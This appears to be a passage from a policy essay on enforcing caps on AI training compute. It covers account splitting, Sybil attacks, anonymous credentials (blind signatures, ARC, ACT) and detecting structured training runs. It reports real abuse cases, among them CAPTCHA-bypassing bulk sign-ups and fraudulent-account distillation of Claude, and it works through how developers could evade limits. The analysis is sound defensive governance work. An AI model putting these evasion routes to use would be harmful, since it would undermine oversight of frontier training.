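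They also modelled how a price would affect use. A company that performs *x* operations pays *a* for each one, and its model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*x*^*k*, where *k* describes how quickly more computation helps. If permits trade at a price *b*, the company does best at

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

Without permits, *b* is zero. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs as much as the computation itself, the company uses 29% less.

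The size of the free allowance doesn't appear in this formula. A company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it, so the operation costs *b* either way. The free allowance is therefore a gift of money. If every account received the same tradable allowance, someone could make money by opening thousands of accounts and selling the permits without running any jobs.

Bornstein and Bedi avoid this by making allowances proportional to output, so two halves of a company receive the same total as the whole. But their exemption for small companies still rewards splitting, because a large company that passed itself off as several small ones could leave the scheme altogether.

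### When a second account pays

A customer gains by splitting its use between accounts if four things are true:

1. The provider applies the rule to each account separately, because it can't tell which accounts have the same owner.
2. Another account costs little to open and keep.
3. The customer can divide the work between accounts without slowing it much.
4. The rule treats two accounts that each use half the compute more leniently than one account that uses all of it.

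KYC checks help the provider link accounts, and a sign-up fee makes accounts more expensive to open. Whether a job can be divided depends on the job and on the network between the chips. Only the fourth condition depends on the form of the allowance.

Suppose a customer needs 100,000 chip-hours and can either use one account or split the hours equally across ten. The table shows the result under five hypothetical rules.

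| Rule for each account | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for every chip-hour | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| First 10,000 chip-hours free, then $1 | $90,000 | $0 |
| $1 for the first 10,000, then $3 | $280,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 for the first 10,000, then $0.50 | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| Provider reports any account above 50,000 | Reported | Not reported |

The free quota, the rising price and the reporting threshold all encourage customers to split their usage across several accounts. The volume discount instead encourages unrelated customers to share an account, which makes it harder for the provider to tell how much each one uses.

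In general, splitting never saves money if

*C*(*x* + *y*) ≤ *C*(*x*) + *C*(*y*)

for all amounts *x* and *y*, where *C*(*x*) is the charge for using *x* on one account. If the two sides are always equal, customers gain nothing by merging accounts either. The only charge of this kind that never falls as use rises is a uniform price.

A uniform price doesn't stop anyone who can afford it. A hard cap does, because an account that reaches it can't buy more at any price. But a hard cap is an extreme case of a rising price, so if it applies to each account separately, customers gain by splitting their use across several accounts, unless extra accounts are expensive or the provider can link them.

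The same thing happens on the network link that five tenants share. With one account each, the policers hold every tenant to two flows and 200 Mb/s. If tenant A opens a second account, it can run four of the link's twelve flows, which gives it a third of the capacity, or 333 Mb/s. The other four tenants drop to 167 Mb/s each, though they have changed nothing. With ten accounts and enough flows to fill them, A would get 714 Mb/s.

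Each policer works correctly throughout. The provider has simply handed out more allowances for the same link, and A has collected the extra ones.

### Telling two strangers apart

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard it is to prevent this. The paper examines how a computer could tell whether two strangers on a network are different parties. If no trusted authority can vouch for them, the only direct test is to set them a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two difficult puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved four results about such tests, and each has a counterpart in cloud accounts.

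A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least ρ different parties. If a provider sets its deposit at $500 because students can't afford more, a developer with $5 million to spare can open 10,000 accounts. The gap between the richest and poorest customers is unusually wide in AI, so a test that students can pass will hardly limit the number of accounts a large laboratory can open.

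The checks must also happen at the same time. Otherwise, a cheat can pass one and then reuse the same resources to pass the next. For example, if a provider returned each deposit after a week, someone could open about fifty accounts a year with the same $500. To prevent this, the provider would have to hold each deposit for as long as the account stayed open.

Asking existing customers to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If three accounts are enough to vouch for a fourth, anyone who obtains three can create as many more as they like. And if several organisations check identities at different times, a party with the resources for only one identity can present a different identity to each group of organisations. If three of twelve organisations must vouch for each identity, that party could obtain four.

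Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority to certify identities, though it may be indirect, such as the organisation that allocates network addresses. His model leaves out direct physical links, such as the household lines that congestion policing relies on, because they already identify whoever is at the other end.

Later researchers found no easy way around this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into eleven approaches. About half of the papers either recommended certification or described the problem without offering a solution. But a provider may not need to be certain that each account belongs to a different customer, because most customers will not open a tenth account if it costs more than it is worth.

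Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in auctions, where one bidder may submit bids under several names. Makoto Yokoo and his colleagues called these false-name bids. Their work covers auctions in which each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders. When every bidder in such an auction uses only one name, each does best by bidding what the goods are worth to it.

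Suppose this auction offers two blocks of chips. A university needs both and bids $10,000. A developer also needs both but values them at only $8,000 together, so an honest bid would lose. Instead, it enters under two names and bids $8,000 for one block under each. Together these bids beat the university's. If the developer had entered only one of them, the university would have won with its $10,000 bid. Adding the other bid replaces that $10,000 win with an $8,000 win for the first false name. The developer therefore pays the $2,000 difference for each bid and gets both blocks for $4,000.

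In 2004, Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved that if bidders are free to stay out rather than take a loss, no auction of bundles can always both prevent gains from false names and give the goods to the bidders who value them most. Yokoo had earlier shown that an auction prevents such gains if a bundle never costs more under one name than its parts would cost under several, which is the auction version of the inequality above. A fixed price per chip-hour meets this condition, but a free quota for each account does not.

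### How cheaply people make accounts

*PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a South African group that mined cryptocurrency on free cloud trials. The group created more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on the platform Heroku. In November 2022, it was opening three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, a site where programmers store and run code. At that rate, it could open 4,300 to 7,200 a day.

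GitHub asked new users to pick out a spiral galaxy from several pictures, a test meant to stop automated sign-ups. The group's software analysed the red in each picture and chose the one with the lowest score on a simple statistic. Another program read the confirmation emails and entered the codes. When a trial ran out or a bill arrived, the group abandoned the account. One of the largest unpaid bills Unit 42 found was only $190, so no single account would have seemed important.

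Another security company, Sysdig, discovered the operation first but found only about 3,000 of the accounts, according to TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining*. Sysdig estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month.

AI developers face the same problem with access to their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by Chinese laboratories to train models on answers from its model Claude. The laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. One reseller ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

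The practice continued after the bans. In September, Anthropic attributed another 5,380 fraudulent accounts to Moonshot, one of the three laboratories, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of accounts. Klein thought stopping them completely was very hard, but slowing them down was still worthwhile.

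Free credits attract resellers too. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that pools AWS accounts to collect their $100 sign-up credits and sells access to Claude for 5% to 15% of the official price. The service had 881 users when researchers found its figures exposed online. In effect, the operator made the free allowance tradable, which AWS had not intended.

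A relay can also hide many people behind one account. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports on servers that pool accounts for AI models and give each customer a separate key. The model's developer sees only the relay and can't tell how many people use it. The most popular relay software includes billing for each user, so the relay's operator may know exactly how much each person used.

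These cases show that accounts are easy to obtain, but not that anyone can assemble a frontier training cluster from thousands of them. Cryptocurrency mining and chatbot queries divide easily into small pieces. A training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly, and a provider might not place chips from unrelated accounts close together.

### Making extra accounts expensive

A provider that doesn't know its customers' names can try to make each extra account cost more than it is worth, which depends on what the customer wants. The service that resold AWS credits would have earned between $5 and $15 from each $100 credit, so a sign-up cost of $20 would probably have ended that business. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) recommends this kind of friction because fraudsters rely on nearly free computing and will look for an easier target.

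A developer avoiding a limit on training has much more to gain. Suppose each account may hold eight H100s and a chip-hour costs $2 (the price assumed throughout). Over ninety days, one account provides about $34,600 of computing. A developer willing to pay 5% extra to escape the limit would spend about $1,700 on each additional account. A non-refundable fee of that size would deter many of the students and small companies that the quota was meant to help.

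A refundable deposit is better because it costs honest customers much less. If the provider takes $5,000 and keeps it when it catches someone splitting, a developer who values the account at $1,700 will lose money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 34%. An honest customer loses about $60 in interest over ninety days, at 5% a year. But some students don't have $5,000 to leave with a provider, and a customer wrongly accused of splitting could lose the whole deposit. The deposit also has to be real money, since Unit 42 found signs of fake or stolen cards.

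Bornstein and Bedi suggested a deposit proportional to the energy a training run will use, partly refunded if the model is efficient. Splitting the run wouldn't change the total deposit, so the customer would have no reward for doing it. But there would also be no penalty unless the provider could detect the split and keep the money.

A provider could also raise an account's quota as the account ages. If an account starts with eight chips and its quota doubles every three months, it will have 128 after a year, and a developer who wants 32,500 would need 254 accounts of that age. This makes it harder to assemble a large cluster on short notice. But a patient developer can let hundreds of accounts age at once, and others may buy old ones. Two of the commercial sponsors of the relay software that Help Net Security describes sell accounts for AI services. The limit would also hold back an honest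 start-up that needs 500 chips this month and can neither wait nor buy old accounts.

A low default quota makes someone evading the limit open more accounts, which gives the provider more chances to notice. The table shows how many accounts they would need to rent 32,500 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 operations in ninety days.

| Quota per account | Accounts needed for 32,500 H100s |
|---|---|
| 8 chips | 4,063 |
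| 64 chips | 508 |
| 512 chips | 64 |

Even with a quota of eight chips, the developer would need only a fifth as many accounts as the largest network Anthropic found. Opening that many is feasible, but using them together without being noticed would be harder. Anthropic linked fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. A cloud provider could look for the same signs, and 4,000 accounts starting work within a minute of each other would be conspicuous.

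Strict quotas also create pressure for exceptions. Universities, security researchers and start-ups are most likely to need more computing than they can afford, so providers run special programmes for them. Anthropic found that fraudsters exploited these programmes more often than any other route, and it responded with stricter verification. A pseudonymous scheme would face the same problem if it made exceptions for customers with little money.

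### What happens at the limit

When a provider thinks an account has used up its allowance, it can slow the customer's work, make new jobs wait, pause a running job, refuse to provide more chips or ask who the customer is. The best choice depends partly on how much harm each option would do if the meter were wrong.

If a provider assumes 40% utilisation but a customer achieves 25%, the customer reaches the limit after using only 62.5% of the allowance. The workload classifier can also mistake inference for training.

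The provider can slow a customer's work by lowering the chips' clock speed or restricting traffic between them. For a chatbot, this may be the least disruptive response, since users get slower answers but the service keeps running. For training, a customer who rents 2,000 H100s at $96,000 a day wastes $48,000 of that when the chips run at half speed. The slowed chips also remain unavailable to anyone else.

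**Queueing.** The provider can let current jobs finish and hold back new ones until the token bucket refills. If it does this by mistake, the customer's new jobs are delayed but no work is lost. Queueing works better for a university with many small jobs than for a developer with a single three-month job, because it won't affect the developer until that job ends.

**Pausing at a checkpoint.** Developers regularly save a copy of a model in training, called a checkpoint, so they can resume after a fault. With some warning, the customer can save a fresh checkpoint and stop without losing much. If the provider cuts the job off without warning, a customer that saves every two hours loses an hour's work on average, or 2,000 chip-hours worth $4,000. That is far less than the cost of running at half speed for a day, provided the billing stops too. Otherwise, a customer with a reservation might pay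 $96,000 a day for chips it can't use. Pausing an inference service, however, cuts off all its users.

Refusing a job before it starts wastes no computation, and cloud providers already refuse requests that exceed an account's quota. Refusal works well for a cap on chips, because the provider knows in advance how many the customer wants. To enforce a limit on operations, the provider has to rely on the customer's estimate of how long the job will take. A wrongly refused customer may miss a deadline or go to another provider.

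The provider can let an account exceed the limit if its owner gives a verified name. This would spare most customers from any check, but a mistaken demand for a name is the hardest mistake to undo. Once the provider learns who owns an account, it can't reverse that the way it can refund wasted chip-hours, and the name would also be attached to everything the account had done before.

A provider should therefore first give the customer a chance to correct any metering error, and then let them choose whether to stop, scale back, or give a name to continue above the limit. One reasonable sequence would be a warning at 80% of the allowance, a hold on new jobs at 100%, and then a pause at the next checkpoint. A public chatbot would need a slower process, to give the customer time to show that real users depend on it.

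Customers can stay under this threshold, like any other, by splitting their compute use across several accounts, so those who identify themselves will tend to be those with the least to hide. A lower threshold would force a developer who splits its use to manage more accounts, but would also require more honest customers to give up their pseudonyms.

### Why a provider might look away

Enforcement can be expensive for the provider as well. The run with 32,500 H100s would bring in about $140 million over ninety days. A provider that turns the developer away loses little of that revenue if other customers are waiting for the chips, but most of it if the chips would otherwise sit idle. It therefore has the strongest reason to ignore the limit when it has many spare chips.

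Companies have worked hard to detect customers with multiple accounts when those accounts cost them money. The cryptocurrency miners left bills unpaid, and the laboratories that copied Claude were using Anthropic's own product to compete with it. But if a developer divides a training run among fifty accounts and pays every bill, the provider would have to spend money to link the accounts and would lose income if it succeeded.

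Briscoe and Sridharan could expect a data centre to enforce congestion limits willingly, because a tenant who exceeds them slows down the provider's other customers. A limit on frontier training protects people outside the data centre, so the provider would need another reason to enforce it, such as the random audits and rising penalties that Christoph proposed.

The penalties would have to be very large. Suppose the provider makes a 20% profit on the $140 million run, or $28 million, and auditors examine one such run in twenty. If an audit always uncovered the violation, the fine would have to exceed $560 million to make ignoring the limit unprofitable on average. If auditors caught only half of the split runs they examined, it would have to exceed $1.1 billion. More frequent audits would allow smaller fines, but the auditors would still have to work out which pseudonymous accounts belonged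 to the same customer.

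## Anonymous credentials that carry one allowance across accounts

A provider can limit a customer's total compute without knowing which accounts belong to them by putting the allowance in an anonymous credential, a token that proves an entitlement without revealing who holds it. The accounts have no allowance of their own. The customer can use the credential from any account, and each job uses up part of the same allowance, so opening more accounts doesn't give them more compute.

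Nobody seems to have tried this with AI chips. The methods come mostly from the web, where sites want to limit how many requests each visitor makes without keeping a record of the visitor.

### Blind signatures and single-use tokens

A blind signature lets an issuer sign a message without reading it. In the version built on RSA, a common encryption method, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. To sign a message, it raises the message to the power *d* and takes the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* and taking the remainder again, which gives back the message.

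A customer who wants a signature on *m* without revealing *m* picks a random number *r* and sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*. The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *m*^*d* × *r*, and the customer divides by *r* to get the signature, *m*^*d*.

In a small example, *N* is 33, *e* is 3 and *d* is 7. The customer wants a signature on 5 and picks 2 as the random number *r*. It computes 5 × 2^3 = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7^7 and returns the remainder, 28. The customer divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14^3 leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and it can't connect them with 5 and 14 because another choice of *r* would have turned almost any other message into the same 7. In practice *N* has more than 600 digits.

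Privacy Pass, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses signatures like these to make single-use tokens. *Anonymous credentials* (2025), a post by the web-traffic filtering company Cloudflare, explains that the signed message is a long random number called a nullifier. When the customer later presents the nullifier and its signature, the site checks that the signature is valid and that the nullifier has not been used before. Cloudflare has accepted such tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, according to its post *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026).

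A site that receives a hundred tokens can't tell whether they came from one visitor or a hundred, as the slides for *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* point out. The limit therefore has to apply when the tokens are issued. An attester, the party that checks whether someone qualifies, might allow each user 100 tokens an hour.

A compute token might permit 10^21 FLOP, which is about 700 hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation, or $1,400 of computing. An attester that allowed each party 1,000 tokens a year would limit that party to 10^24 FLOP a year, however many accounts it used. Cloudflare worries about the overhead of issuing tokens one at a time, which it measured at 2.69 milliseconds of server time and half a kilobyte of traffic per token. This overhead hardly matters for compute, because issuing the 100,000 tokens for a run of 10^26 FLOP would take four and a half minutes of server time,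 and the run would cost about $140 million.

A more serious drawback is that an issuer can't cancel a token after issuing it, so a provider that catches a customer cheating still has to accept that customer's remaining tokens.

### Credentials with a fixed number of uses

In 2006, Jan Camenisch and colleagues published a scheme for "n-times anonymous authentication", in which a single credential produces *n* tokens in each period. The customer's software computes each token's serial number from a secret, the date and a counter, and proves that the counter is within the limit. A customer who tries to exceed the limit has to reuse a counter value, which produces a repeated serial number.

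Repeating one also exposes the cheat. At each use the provider sends a random number *R*, and the customer answers, in simplified form, with

answer = identity + slope × *R*,

where the slope is secret and depends on the counter. Suppose the customer's identity number is 52 and the slope is 7. If *R* is 3, the answer is 73, which reveals nothing, because any identity number would fit with some slope. But if the customer repeats the counter and *R* is now 10, the answer is 122. The answers differ by 49 and the values of *R* by 7, so the slope is 7 and the identity is 73 − 21 = 52. Honest customers stay anonymous, and the provider learns the registered identity of anyone who overspends.

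A recent draft standard, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), also derives many tokens from one credential but leaves out the unmasking. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe a credential that a customer can present a fixed number of times, with each use unlinkable to the others and to the moment of issue. Each use carries a tag,

tag = *H*(context) / (*k* + *i*),

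where *k* is a secret inside the credential, *i* numbers the uses from 0 to *N* − 1, and *H* turns a label for the service into a point on an elliptic curve. Using the same *i* twice gives the same tag, which the provider will notice.

Each website normally has its own context, so a customer gets *N* uses at every site. With five cloud providers, a customer would get five compute allowances instead of one. The providers could fix this by agreeing on a single context, but they would then have to share a list of used tags.

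The Privacy Pass working group took up ARC in February 2026 and dropped it on 22 July because nobody had found an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer, according to the document history of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026), *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*. Both ARC drafts expired on 3 September. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explains that a quantum computer could recover *k* + *i* from every tag, and that tags from one credential would give numbers less than *N* apart. A provider that keeps its records could therefore work out years later which uses came from the same credential.

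### Spending 300 credits out of 1,000

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential holds a balance, and the customer spends part of it and gets the rest back as change. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) gives the example of a customer who buys 1,000 credits to pay for requests to an online service. The same steps would work for computing if each credit stood for 10^21 FLOP and the cloud provider were also the issuer.

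To get the credits, the customer picks a random nullifier *k* and another random number *r*, and sends the issuer

*K* = *k* × *P* + *r* × *Q*.

*P* and *Q* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Every possible *k* has some *r* that would give the same *K*, so *K* reveals nothing about the nullifier. The issuer then adds the amount and signs the result with its secret key *x*:

*A* = (*G* + 1,000 × *C* + *v* × *D* + *K*) / (*x* + *e*).

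*G*, *C* and *D* are more public points, *e* is a random number, and *v* is a context label, which can serve as an expiry date. The customer can't turn the 1,000 into 2,000 without the secret key.

To run a job of 3 × 10^23 FLOP from account A, the customer reveals the nullifier and the 300 credits it will spend, and proves that it holds a valid signature on that nullifier without showing the signature. It must also prove that its balance is large enough. The arithmetic wraps round at a prime of about 2^252, as a clock does at twelve, so a balance of −100 would look like an enormous positive one. To rule this out, the customer writes the remaining 700 credits in binary, as 1010111100, and commits to each of the ten digits separately. It then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they equal the old balance minus 300. Ten binary digits can't represent a number above 1,023, so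 a customer with too few credits can't produce this proof.

The issuer checks the proof, records the nullifier and signs a new token. The customer has already hidden the 700 and a fresh nullifier in the ten commitments, so the issuer can sign without seeing either value.

A week later the customer spends 200 credits from account B, which leaves 500. If the customer then tries to spend 600 from account C, the proof fails, even though the provider doesn't know that the three accounts have the same owner.

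| Step | What the issuer learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issues 1,000 credits | Who applied, if it checks names itself, and when | The nullifier |
| Accepts 300 credits from account A | The nullifier, the price, the time and the context label | Whose credits they are, or the balance |
| Gives change | That the new token is worth 300 less than the old one | The 700 and the new nullifier |
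| Accepts 200 credits from account B | A different nullifier, and the new price and time | That A and B share an owner |

The middle column is enough to identify some customers. Suppose a company announces a model that took 2.87 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the issuer's log contains only one transaction of 287 credits. The issuer can then link the company to an account. Rounding transactions up to standard amounts would help. A customer who spent 300 credits would waste 13, but the job would look like every other 300-credit job. Rounding can't hide a transaction of 60,000 credits, though, if only two companies have ever received that many. Schlesinger and Katz also warn that the network address and timing of a transaction can identify a customer.

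A dishonest issuer could link all of a customer's payments by giving each customer a different context label. Customers would need a way to check that everyone gets the same label and public key.

The protocol would require little computing time or bandwidth from customers and providers. In Cloudflare's tests with up to 1,000 credits, spending credits took 1.7 milliseconds and checking the transaction took 1.8, with about two kilobytes of traffic. Patton considers ACT safe against the quantum attack on privacy that ruled out ARC, though a quantum computer could still forge credits.

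ACT isn't a standard either. Its two drafts date from February 2026 and were due to expire on 17 August. The Internet Engineering Task Force lists both as individual drafts, so no working group has adopted them. Google has published reference software. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger told the working group that Google and Cloudflare were exploring ACT as a way to limit the use of AI agents.

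### A job that runs for weeks

Schlesinger and Meunier (2026) explain in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* that an ACT customer can't make a second payment from a balance until the change from the first has arrived. They intended this restriction because it stops people from sharing copies of a credential and using them at the same time. But it is awkward for compute jobs, which can last much longer than a web request. A job of 300 credits, for example, would keep 758 H100s busy for eleven and a half days.

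The issuer can return unused credits only as part of the change. If an eleven-day job might crash after using 260 of its 300 credits, the provider has to hold the change until the job ends, and the customer can't spend the other 700 credits until then.

Deducting credits daily would mostly solve this. The customer would spend about 26 credits each morning and get its remaining credits back within milliseconds, so it could start another job a moment later. A crash would waste at most one day's credits. If a deduction failed, the provider could pause the job at its next checkpoint.

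A cap on the number of chips held at one time fits less well. The customer would hand over one credit per chip and should get the credits back when it releases the chips. The provider could return them in a new token, but the draft has no way to merge tokens. A customer with tokens for 500 and 400 chips who wanted 800 would have to present both, revealing that they have the same owner.

If the provider catches a customer breaking the rules, it can also refuse to give change. This cancels the customer's remaining 700 credits, which permit almost $1 million of computing, and works like keeping a deposit. But the provider could do the same to an honest customer. Schlesinger and Meunier acknowledge that the customer would have no cryptographic remedy, and suggest that customers keep track of which services behave badly. A pseudonymous customer who wanted to sue would probably have to reveal their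 identity first.

### One credential for each party

A customer who can get ten credentials still gets ten allowances. Preventing account splitting now depends on how credentials are issued instead of how accounts are opened, and somebody still has to make sure that each party registers only once.

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, avoid checking names by counting devices. They give each user a limited batch of Privacy Pass tokens that renews over time. Mozilla (2026) credits them with showing that such limits work, but objects that they depend on device attestation, in which the manufacturer vouches for a device it ultimately controls. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a broader project with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. A critical post on rud.is (2026) predicted that abusers would collect tokens in bulk when they are issued, and that the companies would then fall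 back on device attestation.

Setting a compute allowance per device would not work. A hundred phones at $500 each cost $50,000, and if each phone brought 1,000 credits, their owner would have enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

The attester would therefore have to check companies and their owners, so KYC would still be needed when the credential is issued. But the credential protects privacy better than ordinary KYC, where the cloud provider keeps the customer's name and full record of use together. Even if the issuer checks the customer's papers itself and records that a certain company received 1,000 credits on 3 March, it can't connect the company with any later job except through outside clues such as timing.

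Rescorla and Barnes's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a system designed for automated web visitors, would hide from the issuer even the list of who has credits. An attester checks a bot's operator and signs a statement about the operator. The operator then proves to each website that it holds such a statement, without showing which one. The proof includes a nullifier computed from the website's name and the current period, so the same statement can't yield two credentials for one site in one period. The April 2026 version used ARC for the credentials, and a July 2026 revision uses credentials based on ACT.

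Rescorla and Barnes admit that if registration is cheap and the standards are low, one operator can collect several credentials. They mention a $100 payment as one possible standard, which may deter nuisance users on the web but not a developer who wants another $1.4 million worth of permitted computing. A stricter attester would still have trouble identifying front companies and groups with hundreds of subsidiaries. The cryptography relies on the attester's count of parties, so if the attester mistakes one company for five, that company gets five allowances.

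Exemptions would also let some compute go uncounted against the allowance. A provider might let any account use eight chips without credits so that students don't have to register. A developer with enough accounts could then avoid using credits altogether.

### Several providers, one issuer

In ACT, only someone with the issuer's secret key can check a payment. This works when one company both issues the credits and sells the computing. Five cloud providers could share one allowance by all holding the key, but then any of them could create credits. A provider with its own AI laboratory could give the laboratory 100,000 credits, and they would look the same as everyone else's.

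The providers could instead send every spending request to a common issuer, which would check the proof, look up the nullifier and return a credential for the unspent allowance. The load would be small. If 100,000 jobs each made one request a day for a year, the list of used nullifiers would take up about 1.2 gigabytes. But the issuer would see the size and time of requests across the whole market, and if it broke down, no new job could start anywhere.

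Cloudflare notes that ARC and ACT could be built so that anyone can verify a credential, with some added overhead. Providers would then not need to share a secret key, but they would still need a common list of nullifiers. Without one, a customer could spend the same token at two providers within a minute.

Single-use RSA tokens may suit this purpose better than either newer design. Any provider can already check them with the issuer's public key, the standard is finished, and a customer can use 300 tokens at one provider and 200 at another at the same time. The main drawback is that nobody can cancel a customer's unused tokens, but an issuer could reduce this problem by making them expire every few months.

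A common issuer would also let auditors compare the credits a provider hands in with the computing its chips can do. A provider with 40,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in ninety days, so it should hand in about 123,000 credits. If it hands in far fewer, it has either left chips idle or let someone compute without credits. The auditor could detect the shortfall without identifying any customers. Comparing credits issued with credits spent would eventually expose large-scale forgery, but would not identify the forger.

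### Credits for sale

Customers can also pass credits to others. In ACT, a holder can "spend" zero credits, which cancels the old nullifier and produces a new token with the same balance that the issuer can't link to the old one. Schlesinger and Katz recommend this for transferring a token to another party.

Suppose a regulator gives 1,000 credits a year to each of 500 companies, and most of them use 50, leaving 950 that are worth nothing to them. A developer planning a run of 10^26 operations has 1,000 credits of its own and needs 99,000 more. If it offers 5% of the price of the computing, or about $70 a credit, each seller would receive nearly $67,000. The developer would need about 104 sellers and would spend $7 million, on top of the $140 million for the computing.

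Selling allowances isn't cheating under a tradable permit system like Christoph's, which is designed to allow it. But a limit on what any one party may train stops working once that party can buy other people's allowances.

In 2001, Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed discouraging people from lending credentials by tying all of a person's credentials to one secret key. Anyone who lent out one credential would also lend out everything else the key opened, such as a bank account. This might stop a company from handing its key to a stranger, but it wouldn't stop the company from keeping the key and paying for the stranger's jobs with its own credits, as a reseller might.

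The provider could require each job to draw on a single balance. A developer who bought many balances of 1,000 credits then couldn't use them for a 100,000-credit run, unless it could make the run look like a hundred separate jobs.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare's 2026 post describes a "rate limit trilemma": "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". A decentralised, anonymous system can't hold anybody to account, because a visitor blocked by one site comes back as somebody new. Most of the web works this way. Logging in through an account with a large company gives accountability without one central authority, but the company learns where its users go. Combining anonymity with accountability probably requires governance, meaning an authority that sets and enforces rules. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that provides both for the same party.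 The closest precedent it can find is the system of certificates that authenticate websites, where an organisation that issues certificates carelessly faces consequences.

Cloudflare offers this as an observation about the web, without proof, but Douceur's argument for a certifying authority lends it some support.

Separating the issuer from the provider divides up the information, so that the attester knows the customer's name and the provider knows how much computing each account uses. This makes a limit both anonymous and enforceable, but it still needs a central authority, so the trilemma remains. If a company registers with three honest attesters, it receives 3,000 credits even though none of them has made a mistake. To prevent this, the attesters have to compare their lists, which creates a central register. *MoLE Protocols* (2026), a draft that followed a workshop reported by Schlesinger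 (2026), would let a customer prove that some trusted organisation has endorsed it without revealing which. This protects privacy well, but doesn't by itself show whether another organisation has endorsed the same customer.

Decentralisation matters less for compute than for the web. Cloudflare considers it mandatory on the open web, where anyone should be able to build a browser and visit any site. Few companies can rent out tens of thousands of connected accelerators, and governments already license many exports of the chips, so a single register of large customers would add only modestly to existing centralisation. But whoever ran the register would also decide who may train large models, so a company they turned away would need somewhere to appeal.

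The accountability would also be narrow. A credential can limit how much compute a customer uses, but it doesn't help anyone find a customer who stays within the limit and trains something illegal. The provider could close the account and keep the money left in it, but it couldn't find the customer's other accounts. The attester couldn't refuse the customer a new credential next year, because it wouldn't know whom to refuse. A court order wouldn't help, since no record would connect the customer's name with the job.

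Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's system had an optional remedy for this. The customer attaches its encrypted name to each use, with a proof that the encryption contains the right name, and a trusted party holds the decryption key. A court could then have a customer identified, but anyone who held or stole the key could identify every customer.

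## Splitting a training run across accounts and providers

An anonymous credential can limit a customer's compute across accounts only if every job draws on it and each customer holds only one. If either condition fails, the provider has to work out from the jobs themselves which ones belong together.

Compute structuring means dividing or disguising a training run so that no part of it reaches a regulatory threshold. The name comes from banking. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so a customer with $50,000 might split it into six deposits. Doing this to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. Banks catch some of it by adding up the cash that one person deposits on the same day, which they can do because they know who owns each account.

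Unlike the six deposits, which are independent once made, the parts of a training run have to pass a model, or changes to it, from one to another, and a provider may notice the transfer.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) sorts the possible methods into three classes. In sequential structuring, the developer trains a model in stages, each continuing from the last. In parallel structuring, the developer trains copies of the model at the same time across several accounts or providers and combines their progress. In masking, the developer disguises a training job as something else, such as inference or a weather simulation.

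### Five assumptions

Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect all three, which rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training jobs.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without looking at its content.
3. Providers can check their customers' identities.
4. Providers may report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a regulator.
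5. Developers want to finish a new model within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist don't expect to stop a determined developer for ever, so their fifth assumption sets how much delay counts as success. They count the method as "effectively safe" if evasion stretches a training run to three years or more, because the rest of the field will have moved on by then.

They expect the fourth assumption to be the hardest to achieve, since governments with different laws would have to cooperate. They suggest that the reports could use customer identifiers instead of legal names. This is close to a pseudonymous scheme, except that under the third assumption some provider has already checked the name behind each identifier.

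### Two algorithms

The first algorithm classifies one job at a time. If the customer declares that the job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with thresholds: the job's total operations (threshold *C*), its operations per second (*R*) and the bandwidth between its machines (*B*). A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, a job that reaches one or two counts as potentially training, and a job that reaches none counts as non-training.

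For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting *C* at 10^24, because many smaller jobs may add up to one large run. *B* should match the best current connections between GPUs. *R* should be low enough that training a frontier model while staying below it would take at least three or four years. They give no figure for *R*, but 10^26 operations spread over three years is about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second.

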